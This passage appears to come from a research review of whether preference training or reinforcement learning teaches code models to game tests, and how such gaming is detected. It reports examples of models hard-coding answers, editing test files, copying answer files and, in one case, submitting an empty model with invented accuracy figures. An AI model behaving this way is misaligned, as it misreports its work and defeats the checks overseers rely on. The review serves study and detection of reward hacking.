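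One task in the paper, removing the first and last occurrence of a character from a string, shows how such a bug can survive. The paper gives one program from the untrained model, two from supervised models and three from DPO models. All six remove either the first two occurrences or every occurrence. For the word "banana" and the letter "a", the correct result is "bnan", but the programs return "bnna" or "bnn". They are right whenever the character appears no more than twice, so all six would pass a suite with only such strings, and DPO pairs based on that suite could not teach the model to avoid the mistake.

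### When a model writes the tests

Good tests are scarce, so some developers have a model write them. In *CodeDPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) generated 15 programs and 15 tests per task and scored each set against the other. Every program and test starts with a score of 1. In each round, a program's new score is (1 − d) times its old score plus d times the total score of the tests it passes. Each test's score changes in the same way, based on the programs that pass it.

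Their small example has three programs and d = 0.5. Program A passes tests 1 and 2, B passes only test 1, and C passes only test 3. After two rounds, A scores 2.69, B scores 1.75 and C scores 1.00. B and C each pass one test, but B ranks higher because A also passes test 1. For the real dataset, the researchers used ten rounds with d = 0.85 and obtained 93,000 pairs for correctness and 21,000 for speed.

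In a check on HumanEval, the rank correlation between mutual scores and the programs' actual accuracy was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for counting passed tests and 0.61 for requiring a program to pass every generated test. A test that accepts every program doesn't affect the ranking under mutual scoring, since it adds the same amount to every program's score. But if most of the programs share an error and some of the generated tests expect the wrong answer, those programs and tests raise each other's scores.

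The researchers also trained models on pairs chosen by simpler rules. Each cell below gives the HumanEval and HumanEval+ scores in percent, followed by the gap between them in points.

| How the pairs were chosen | DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | Phi-2-2.7B | MagiCoder-S-DS-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 31.53 / 28.65 (2.9) | 48.78 / 46.34 (2.4) | 73.17 / 68.29 (4.9) |
| Passed all generated tests or not | 34.75 / 29.89 (4.9) | 49.39 / 48.17 (1.2) | 76.22 / 68.90 (7.3) |
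| Most against fewest tests passed | 37.19 / 31.09 (6.1) | 50.60 / 49.39 (1.2) | 78.66 / 70.73 (7.9) |
| Mutual scoring | 42.07 / 38.04 (4.0) | 57.32 / 51.83 (5.5) | 83.54 / 76.22 (7.3) |
| Random | 21.34 / 18.29 (3.0) | 22.56 / 18.90 (3.7) | – |

For DeepSeekCoder and MagiCoder, the two simpler rules raised the weak-test score two to five times as much as the strong-test score. Phi-2 showed the opposite on HumanEval, but with the pass-all rule its MBPP gap widened from 10.9 to 14.0 points. These are single runs on small benchmarks, so the differences between rules are only suggestive. The damage from random pairs, however, is much too large to be noise. Part of it may come from an extra loss term, which trains the model to imitate the preferred program as well as rank it higher.

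*CodeDPO* shows that preference training can also widen the benchmark gap when it produces large gains, which the light runs by Nechnech and colleagues did not. The gap widened mostly because the models passed more tests. Across eight models trained with mutual scoring, the average score rose by 10.0 points on HumanEval and 8.1 on HumanEval+, so the average gap grew from 4.5 to 6.4 points. If every model had kept its accepted-error share, the higher pass rates alone would have widened the gap to 5.5 points. Almost all of the remaining increase came from StarCoder2-7B, whose gap rose from 5.5 to 14.0 points. On MBPP, the average gap grew by only 0.4 points.

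### Many doubtful tests against a few good ones

In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared synthetic tests with the tests that come with APPS. GPT-4o wrote the inputs for the synthetic tests. The model in training, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, then wrote many programs, and the most common output for each input became the expected answer. A preferred program had to pass a minimum share of these tests and beat the rejected program by a set margin, but it didn't have to pass them all. The researchers also formed pairs from unfinished programs, scoring each one by completing it several times.

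| Training | Average tests per problem | APPS | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| Preference pairs, APPS tests | 5.16 | 16.9 | 22.9 |
| Preference pairs, synthetic tests | 9.95 | 17.4 | 23.4 |
| Preference pairs, fewer synthetic tests | at most 5.16 | 14.8 | 21.1 |

Only 62.68% of the synthetic tests agreed with a reference program, yet the model trained on them scored half a point higher on both benchmarks than the one trained on the APPS tests. Jiao and colleagues suggest that fewer wrong programs passed because there were more tests. When they discarded synthetic tests until no problem had more than its APPS suite did, the results fell below those of supervised training. Five tests aren't necessarily too few, since the APPS suites were equally small and worked well. More likely, so few synthetic tests can't make up for the wrong ones among them.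 The half-point advantage is also small, and on HumanEval the APPS tests did slightly better (73.8% against 73.2%).

Two further rounds with new problems raised the APPS score from 17.4% to 19.1%, although the share of valid tests never exceeded 67%. Self-made labels therefore didn't make performance progressively worse over three rounds. But majority voting, like the agreement scores discussed earlier, can favour common bugs. Jiao and colleagues did not report how many preferred programs had such bugs, and measured only pass rates on new problems.

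More recent work tries to find the accepted errors before training. Nechnech and colleagues (2026) found conflicting labels, where a program passed but one of its functions failed, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without them. On the hard part of BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, the model scored 12.8% when they kept the conflicts and penalised the faulty functions, and 11.5% when they left the conflicts out, which was no better than using whole-program labels alone. On LiveCodeBench the scores were 12.7% and 11.9%. These gains amount to a few tasks, but the method also beat whole-program training on both benchmarks across three random seeds.

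The function tests seem to find real faults. In programs that failed overall, replacing the functions that failed their tests with reference versions repaired 74.9% of the programs, compared with 32.9% when the functions were chosen at random. Labels from a language model were much less reliable. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the tests on 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones, and training on its labels lowered performance. Developers who want to clean up preference pairs are therefore better off running more code than using a model to judge it, at least with a judge of this kind.

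### Whose programs fill the pairs

A fixed dataset may contain another model's programs, including ones that cheat, as happened with the o4-mini solutions in Countdown-Code. Miao and colleagues studied a more ordinary question, whether preference pairs built from another model's answers are useful at all. They built datasets from the answers of CodeQwen1.5-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, then trained each model on the other's pairs. About 3,000 pairs, either in total or per model, were enough for a short DPO run.

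Training on another model's preference pairs can make a model worse, but it doesn't always. DeepSeek-Coder improved on all four benchmark scores with its own pairs. With CodeQwen's pairs, its MBPP score fell from 74.3% to 73.5%, MBPP+ from 65.1% to 64.0% and HumanEval+ from 70.7% to 69.5%, while HumanEval rose from 76.8% to 77.4%. The gap between its two HumanEval scores therefore widened by 1.8 points, or three tasks. CodeQwen improved on all four scores with DeepSeek-Coder's pairs, though less than with its own.

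Miao and colleagues also argue that DPO can reduce the risk of reward hacking that comes with flawed, hand-written reward rules, because it learns finer distinctions than a rule that gives every failing program the same reward. They did not measure reward hacking, and their pairs came from unit tests, so a program that gamed those tests would have been a preferred answer. In their two examples, DPO does distinguish between faulty programs, but not by how often they are correct. The first example is a pair of programs that return the same value for every integer and differ only in how they are written, yet the trained model's implicit rewards for them (β times the log of the probability ratio ρ) are 0.74 apart. In the second, the program with the higher implicit reward is wrong on every input, while the other is sometimes right.

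### How far training moves the model

Longer preference training can also make a model worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven values of β for each. Smaller values let the model move further from its starting point. GPT-4 judged how often a model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

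Quality rose at first as the models moved away from their starting points, then fell. Many of the runs with a small β were at their best after only 25% of the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a formula from earlier work on reinforcement learning describes the pattern well:

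$$\text{quality} \approx d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b are fitted to the results, and the curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1.

Neither the DPO loss nor a model's accuracy in ranking the preferred summary above the rejected one was a good guide to the decline in summary quality. This may matter for code, because Zhang, Li and colleagues trained for 10 passes through their data and Gee and colleagues for 30, and both groups kept the model version with the lowest validation loss.

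Applying the result to code is an inference. Summaries have no unit tests, and the preferences came from people, who may favour features such as length. The experiment also had no equivalent of a visible-test pass rate, so it shows quality falling but not a gap widening. A code model's held-out pass rate could likewise peak early while its visible pass rate keeps rising. The model could also hold up better, because test results are less subjective than human preferences, or worse, because a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time.

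Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also found that weaker models relied more on simple features, above all length. Code models, too, can pick up features that nobody intended to reward. When Gee and colleagues trained CodeLlama-13B on pairs of passed and failed programs, the median length of its working MBPP programs fell from 223 to 126 characters. The change was probably harmless, since pass@1 rose from 23.7% to 34.1% and much of the shortening in their DPO models came from leaving out comments and unnecessary function calls. StarCoder-1B's programs, however, became longer.

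### Learning from demonstrations of gaming

The clearest evidence that fixed data can teach test gaming comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate a fixed set of gaming demonstrations, and the models then exploited flawed evaluations in new tasks. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) reused their data. It also describes a check for code, in which a judge reads the program and flags it if it works only for the few tests in the prompt.

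Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025), reports experiments on programming problems. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on solutions that hard-coded the expected results. They counted a program as hacking if it passed the test in the prompt but failed the others, a measure that can include ordinary bugs. Inoculation prompts like those in the Countdown-Code experiments made the model less likely to hack, and it still learned to write working code. Instructions unrelated to hacking were much less effective.

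None of these models learned from preference pairs, so their results may overestimate or underestimate how much gaming DPO would teach. Half or all of the answers in these datasets could be cheats, while weak tests would normally let a much smaller share into DPO pairs. But DPO also lowers the relative probability of the rejected program, which may be an honest attempt with one mistake. If developers add an imitation term, as Zhang, Li and colleagues did, the model also learns to imitate the gaming program in each mislabelled pair.

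### The missing measurement

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trained a code model with DPO on pairs from weak tests and then measured either test gaming or failures on hidden tests for the same tasks. The lack of reported gaming under DPO may therefore reflect a lack of measurement. The 2024 studies reported benchmark pass rates, which would not reveal a model that gamed only the tests it could read. Some of these studies also gave the model little opportunity to cheat, because it never saw the tests that labelled its programs.

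To fill this gap, researchers would have to sample new programs from the trained model, because inspecting the preference pairs would not be enough. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes offline preference training as mostly changing how often a model uses behavior already available to it. It warns that a curated set of answers can miss failures that appear only when the model generates its own. A model could therefore learn from pairs that look clean and still game a test it can read or edit.

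## What do comparisons of the two methods show?

A few studies have trained models with both kinds of method, but they measured how many problems the models solved, not the gap between visible-test and held-out performance. Comparisons of released models measure cheating, but those models differ in many ways besides whether their developers used reinforcement learning or preference training.

### PPO and DPO on contest problems

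Xu and colleagues, whose theorem about DPO came up earlier, also ran an early comparison on code. They fine-tuned CodeLlama models of three sizes on solutions to APPS problems, then trained them further with either PPO or iterative DPO. In PPO, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed all of a problem's tests and 0 otherwise. For DPO, the model wrote five programs per problem, and the tests determined which were correct. If all five failed, the researchers used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred program.

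The table gives pass@5 in percent at the three difficulty levels of APPS.

| Model | Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Supervised | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| | Iterative DPO | 20.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| | PPO | 29.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| CodeLlama-13B | Supervised | 33.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| | Iterative DPO | 33.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| | PPO | 36.4 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| CodeLlama-34B | Supervised | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
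| | Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| | PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Iterative DPO lowered every score. PPO did nothing for the 7B model but more than doubled the 34B model's score on competition problems.

The PPO result depended heavily on tuning. With a batch size of 64 and none of the paper's recommended changes, PPO cut the 34B model's scores to 18.0, 2.4 and 1.1, far below those of iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages brought them back to about the supervised level. Larger batches and a slowly moving reference model supplied the rest of the gain. Had Xu and colleagues stopped at the plain version, they would have concluded that DPO was better. We can't tell how much similar work on iterative DPO would have helped. (GRPO normalises advantages as part of its definition, so it would probably avoid the worst of these failures.)

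Iterative DPO did much better in the same paper's dialogue experiments. On average, a reward model not used in training scored DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718, so training on fresh answers closed almost two thirds of the distance between DPO and PPO. Iterative DPO may have done worse on code partly because of how the researchers built the training pairs. On hard problems, all five of the model's attempts would usually fail, and the preferred program then came from the dataset. In many pairs, therefore, only the rejected program was newly generated by the model.

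The results on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems, were more extreme. Here the offline DPO pairs came entirely from the dataset's correct and incorrect programs. Each 34B model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, ran them on the public tests in the problem description, and submitted ten for the hidden tests. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2% and offline DPO none. After one pass through the data, the offline DPO model wrote meaningless code fragments. This fits the earlier point that the DPO loss can fall while probability moves to programs that appear in no pair.

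These comparisons don't show which method widens the gap between public-test and hidden-test performance. The offline DPO model fails both sets of tests, so its gap is zero, and a ranking by gap alone would put it first. The scoring on CodeContests also hides wrong programs that pass the public tests, as pass@k does for any k above 1.

Xu and colleagues describe the feedback from test cases as nearly perfect, which is doubtful given how small the APPS suites were in Jiao and colleagues' experiment. Xu and colleagues evaluated their models only with the tests that came with APPS, not with a stronger suite for the same problems. PPO's higher scores could therefore include a larger, smaller, or unchanged share of incorrect programs that passed the tests.

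### Online preference training on a newer code model

Online DPO matched GRPO in the mathematics experiment described earlier, by Lanchantin and colleagues. For code, the closest recent evidence is in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Its title refers to reinforcement learning, but its training method uses the DPO loss, so the categories "reinforcement learning" and "preference training" can overlap.

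The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on LiveCodeBench problems for three rounds. For each problem, the model wrote two programs, and the one that passed more tests became the preferred answer. Ties went to the program with fewer compilation or runtime errors. They compared ordinary online DPO with three versions that add an exploration bonus, which encourages the model to try answers that earlier comparisons covered poorly. Their own version, DEPO, measures that coverage from the model's internal representations of past answers. The table gives pass@1 on separate problems.

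| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Online DPO | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

Online preference training improved the scores here, whereas iterative DPO had lowered them for CodeLlama. The large gain on medium problems may be unreliable, because the model reportedly solved fewer medium problems than hard ones before training, which suggests an error in the baseline evaluation or a small sample. The gains on easy and hard problems are more believable but much smaller, at 1.5 and 1.8 points for ordinary online DPO.

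The researchers did not include a GRPO or offline DPO model in this experiment, and they did not measure the gap between visible-test and held-out performance. The labelling rule also has the weakness of partial credit described earlier, so online DPO could learn to game the tests one at a time. An exploration bonus might speed up that learning if programs that game the tests look unlike the ones already compared, but nobody has checked.

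A separate test of the sampling method shows why fresh answers can be misleading as well as useful. When training a general assistant, Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared pairs of answers written entirely by the current model with pairs that mixed an answer from the previous round with one from the initial model. After three rounds, the fresh pairs gave a higher average reward (0.21 against −2.63) but nearly the same win rate (92.5% against 91.7%). The same model supplied the training labels and awarded these scores, so the improvement is comparable to a code model's improvement on visible tests. It is unclear how much of it a more reliable judge would confirm.

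### Preference training before online training

Developers can combine the two methods by running DPO first and then reinforcement learning. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) claims that cautious DPO training, with a large β that keeps the model near its starting point, makes reward hacking worse in the reinforcement learning stage.

Researchers trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on general preference data, using β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each resulting model online on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The online reward was the average score from three small reward models, and the researchers checked it against the accuracy of the final answers. They divided the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. Their measure of damage is the sum of this difference over the run, with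 negative values counted as zero. It rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

The ordering is weak evidence, since three unrelated numbers come out in increasing order one time in six. The model with the smallest β may also have received the lowest damage score because of an unlucky first measurement, not because it exploited the reward less. The difference between its two ratios fell to about minus three million, which is roughly what the formula gives if the measured accuracy was zero at the start and 36% later, because the denominator is then just a constant of about 0.0000001. The damage score counts all such drops as zero.

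The online stage also differed between the models. It penalized moving away from the DPO model, and the researchers scaled that penalty with β, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the offline stage.

The paper's own results also conflict with the proposed explanation. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a large β reduces *entropy*, meaning that the model spreads its probability over fewer possible next words, and that this lack of variety makes it prone to exploiting the reward models. But entropy after DPO was about 0.81 to 0.82 for all three models, and during online training it rose slightly in the one with the largest β. The derivation in the paper's appendix gives the opposite result, that entropy rises with β or stays constant.

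The experiment also had no model that skipped DPO, so it couldn't show whether preference training helps or harms compared with going straight to online training. And learned reward models fail in different ways from unit tests. The Countdown-Code experiment raises a more plausible worry for code, because a small share of cheating examples in supervised fine-tuning led some models to cheat heavily under GRPO. Training on DPO pairs in which the preferred program games the tests might also make a model more likely to cheat in later RL, though nobody seems to have tested this.

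### Released models before and after reinforcement learning

Another approach is to compare how often finished models from the same family cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs or speeding up a program. The models worked in a sandbox with a command line and Python, and a grader outside it recomputed the correct results. All the tasks could be done honestly, but the sandbox also contained shortcuts, including answer files and checking scripts that the models could read.

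DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). Both come from the same base model. Thaman describes V3's later training as focused on supervised fine-tuning, whereas R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

In one case, R1-Zero's task was to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the checking script, found that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

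Both models in this comparison were trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 (2024) describes a reinforcement learning stage that used GRPO after supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning, of a different kind, and none of the supervised training that teaches a model to behave like an assistant. It may cheat more because of the additional reinforcement learning or because it lacked that supervised training. Thaman calls the comparison observational and doesn't claim that it isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

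V3's reported shortcut rates are hard to reconcile with the number of steps tested. Thaman reports ten instances of each of the four kinds of task, with six steps per instance, so a single shortcut would be 1.7% of the 60 steps for that kind. V3's rates are between 0.4% and 0.8%, which can't be simple proportions of those steps. The overall difference between the models is too large for this discrepancy to explain, but it is less certain that the difference appears in each of the four kinds of task.

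The exploit rate also differs from the gap between visible-test and held-out performance. In one of the log tasks, OpenAI's o3 found a file with the answers and copied them. This counts as an exploit, but it would add nothing to the gap because the submission was correct. An honest program with a bug can add to the gap without counting as an exploit. R1-Zero cheated more often than V3, but it also succeeded slightly more often on the grader's hidden checks (81.2% against 77.8%).

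*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models on eight tasks, three of which involved coding. In two of the coding tasks, the model had to solve a LiveCodeBench problem, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a program could pass every test only by violating the specification. The model got three attempts, with feedback after each, and by default could decline to submit anything.

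In all four pairs, the model with more reinforcement learning cheated more, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% on tasks without coding and 301% on coding tasks, where the rate roughly quadrupled. These increases are relative, so 170% could mean going from 1% to 2.7% or from 20% to 54%.

Three of the pairs consisted of an ordinary model and one trained to reason at length: DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, and Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. The reasoning models may have cheated more partly because they were better able to. In a data-entry task, for example, the earlier models sometimes did not get far enough to have a chance to cheat. Longer reasoning may also contribute. When the researchers gave six other models a larger reasoning budget without further training, all six cheated more, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

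The fourth pair, two versions of OLMo-3-32B-Think, is the only one for which the researchers mention DPO. The earlier version had learned from reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, both trained with reinforcement learning. The later version added DPO and reinforcement learning. Its cheating rate was 32% higher, the smallest increase of the four. This doesn't show that DPO kept the increase small, because the earlier version may already have learned some cheating from the models it imitated. DPO could also have caused part of the increase. Testing the model after DPO but before reinforcement learning would separate their effects.

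The size of the effect depends heavily on the tasks and the exact models. R1-Zero cheated about 23 times as often as V3 on Thaman's benchmark, whereas R1 cheated only 56% more often than V3 in the other study. R1 and R1-Zero are different models, and there is less room for a large relative increase on tasks where V3 already cheats often. In both studies, more reinforcement learning went with more cheating, but neither gives a number that would apply to a new code model. Neither compares a model trained with DPO to one trained with GRPO instead.

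### The spread among current models

The leading models of late 2026 cheat at very different measured rates, although their developers all appear to rely on reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning alone does not determine how often a model cheats. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested models on 25 scenarios in which they could score well without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan's own announcement (2026) gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for five Anthropic and OpenAI models, not including GPT-6.2 Astra.

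Gray Swan also runs private evaluations for AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself and controls what it publishes.

With only 25 scenarios, small differences mean little. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, which would be enough to explain the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The difference between 4% and 63% is harder to dismiss, because it is equivalent to cheating every time in about fifteen more scenarios.

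The Center for AI Safety found a similarly wide range with its benchmark *CheatBench* (2026), which gives equal weight to ten categories of cheating in areas from mathematical research to coding and office work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports overall cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok.

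Claude does well and Grok badly on both benchmarks, so the results reflect something about the models and not only the choice of tasks. But the scores differ between the benchmarks, and the ranking may too. Muse Spark had the second-lowest rate on CheatBench, so any OpenAI model in that comparison cheated at least 39% of the time. On Gray Swan's scenarios, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. According to the CheatBench paper, a low score shows only that a model did not take the particular opportunities to cheat that the researchers planted.

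The single-method experiments described earlier suggest other possible causes of this spread. Developers may have removed loopholes from their training tasks, filtered cheating out of their fine-tuning data, or penalised it during reinforcement learning. Each of these measures had large effects in small models. The starting model also matters. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was unexpectedly hard to get models to cheat by training them with reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers suspect that Qwen3 models tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. In their supervised fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily.

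We can't tell from the benchmarks which of these explanations is right, because the developers don't publish enough about their training. A low cheating rate also doesn't show that reinforcement learning was harmless in that model, since it may have made cheating more common before later training suppressed it. Still, the rates vary so much that it's hard to predict a model's behavior from the name of its training method. A GRPO model trained on tasks that are well guarded against cheating could easily cheat less than a DPO model trained on carelessly chosen preference pairs.

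Suppression may also be less effective on harder tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard version of Thaman's tasks. On a harder version, which had the same shortcuts but took more work to solve without them, they used shortcuts in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases. Neither increase is large enough to be reliable on its own, but rates rose in all 13 models, and R1-Zero's rose from 13.9% to 22.3%.

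Changing the environment had a larger effect than most of these differences between models. Thaman also ran the tasks with stricter checks, protection for the grading files and fewer files for the model to read. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). The models were the same, so most of the cheating had depended on the shortcuts being easy to reach. Since the models were already trained, the result doesn't show what they would have learned if their developers had guarded the training tasks in the same way.

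## How can test gaming be told apart from an honest bug?

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns True if a whole number above 1 is prime and False otherwise. The visible tests check 2, 7, 12 and 20. Program A divides the number by 2, 3, 4 and so on, and returns False as soon as one divides it exactly. It should try every divisor up to and including the square root, rounded down, but it stops one short. Program B returns True for 2 and 7 and False for every other number.

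Programs A and B are both wrong but pass the visible tests, so both are accepted errors. A has an honest bug, while B games the tests. Their results differ on other tests.

| Tests | Correct answers | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible: 2, 7, 12, 20 | True, True, False, False | passes all | passes all |
| Held-out: 9, 25 | False, False | fails both | passes both |
| Replacements: 3, 11, 14, 22 | True, True, False, False | passes all | fails 3 and 11 |

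With 9 and 25 as the held-out tests, A has a test gap of 100 points and B has none. If the researchers instead hold out the four replacements and require a program to pass every test, B has a gap of 100 points and A has none. The raw gap therefore depends on which tests they hold out, and a gap of any size can come from honest bugs, test gaming or both.

### Stronger tests of the same behavior

A careful programmer would add tests for 9 and 25 because trial division that stops too early reports the squares of primes as prime. Programmers choose such tests to find mistakes in real attempts, but B passes them because it returns False for almost every input, and False is correct for both numbers.

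Random inputs would give different results. Between 2 and 100, A is wrong on eight numbers (4, 6, 8, 9, 15, 25, 35 and 49) and B on 23, which are all the primes except 2 and 7. Ten random tests from this range would catch A just under 60% of the time and B more than 90% of the time. Up to a million, A is wrong on only 205 numbers and B on 78,496, so random tests from this larger range would hardly ever catch A. A stronger suite may therefore catch mostly bugs or mostly gaming, depending on how its developers chose the inputs, and the failures alone don't show which it caught.

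### Equivalent replacements

Testing the code on 3, 11, 14 and 22 instead of the visible inputs keeps the same mix of two primes and two even composites. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used this idea on logic puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Each puzzle described some trains and labelled them eastbound or westbound, and the model had to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A weak checker tested only whether the answer gave the listed trains the right labels, so a model could pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one. The researchers then renamed every train and car, left properties such as colour unchanged, and checked the same answer again. This second check rejects an answer that lists the old names but still accepts a real rule.

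In these puzzles, a failure after renaming is strong evidence of a shortcut, because a real rule can't depend on the names. Numbers are harder to swap. If someone had replaced 12 with 15 because both are composite, A would have failed, since it never tries 3 as a divisor of 15. Replacements can also miss gaming. A program that returns True for 2 and for every odd number passes all the visible tests and all the replacements, and fails on 9 and 25. It gets the same results as A on all ten tests, although it never looks for divisors.

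Out of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5-nano took a shortcut on 368 and the full GPT-5 on four. Helff and colleagues classify GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and several other models as not trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, though for OpenAI's models this is a presumption. None of these models took a shortcut. OLMo-3-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, also took none, but OLMo-3.1-32B, which had more of the same training, took 13.

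The researchers also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model for about 500 steps each. One received its reward from the weak checker and the other from the check after renaming. With the weak checker, answers earned about the same reward before and after renaming until around step 250, but by the end the gap had grown to about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the stricter check, the two rewards stayed close throughout. Both copies started from a model that had already been through DPO, and neither had a gap at first. But nobody ran DPO against the weak checker, so the experiment doesn't compare DPO with reinforcement learning. It also had only one run per condition and used one type of puzzle.

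### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes tests so that they conflict with the task description. In the paper's example, code passes the altered test only if it reports that 7 is not prime. A model can pass this test by adding a special case for 7, but not by following the description.

This measures what a model tends to do, and it can't classify a finished program. Both A and B return True for 7, so both fail the altered test. The researchers would have to show the altered tests to the models that wrote A and B and see what they write. The model that wrote B would presumably leave 7 off its list and pass.

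Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating, which is nearly always right. But if the altered test requires 9 to be prime, A passes by accident because of its bug. On SWE-bench, a set of real software issues to fix, the researchers discarded the 8.8% of altered tests that either the reference solution or an unchanged program passed. That check would not catch an accident like A's, and they could not run it on the contest problems from LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions for them. Another version of the benchmark avoids the problem by keeping the original test next to the altered one, since no function that always gives the same answer for 9 can pass both.

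With a single altered test, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks (3 of 103). The rates also depended heavily on the instructions. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the LiveCodeBench tasks under a loose prompt, but on 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On SWE-bench, letting it refer a task to a person reduced its rate from 54% to 9%. Such a cheating rate applies only to a particular model and setting, and it can't be converted into a gap between visible-test and held-out performance.

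It may also be weak evidence about ordinary tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), which presents a benchmark where most tasks have honest solutions, points out that many of the recorded cheats corrected a wrong test. The instructions forbade this, but a developer might well have wanted it.

### Edited test files

Comparing the test files before and after a run shows whether the model changed them. Programs A and B don't change them, so this check would find nothing in either. How much gaming the check catches depends on the model. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of changing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including values that compare as equal to any text and functions that count their calls and return a different answer the second time.

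A model can also edit test files without gaming the tests. In several *EvilGenie* runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the test script after a correct solution had passed, probably because it had been trained to clean up files it had made. In another run it changed the script, but its final program also passed the original version. Researchers can restore the original files before scoring so that edits don't affect the measured gap, and count the edits separately.

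### Reasoning cut short

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that games the tests may have its answer near the start of that reasoning, even if it goes on to write a long and plausible derivation. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, tested for this by cutting the reasoning off at several points, making the model answer immediately, and measuring the reward each time. Their TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against cutoff point.

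Suppose the researchers cut the reasoning at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length. If the forced answers earn 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, the score is 0.25. If they earn 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the score is 0.875, which suggests that the model needed little of the reasoning it wrote. The researchers flag a response if it scores above the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

The model that wrote B could have done so almost immediately, because the visible tests contained everything it needed, whereas the model that wrote A had to choose an algorithm. But primality is such a familiar exercise that most models could write trial division without any reasoning, so A might also get a high score. The method works only on problems where an honest solution takes more effort than the shortcut.

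Wang and colleagues trained small models on programming problems with planted loopholes. In one version the prompt included the solution, and in another any program containing the word "else" earned full reward. To identify responses that relied on a hint, they replaced the hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged. With the solution in the prompt, the detection method TRACE scored about 0.6. A larger model that read the reasoning scored below 0.1, because the reasoning looked like an honest solver's.

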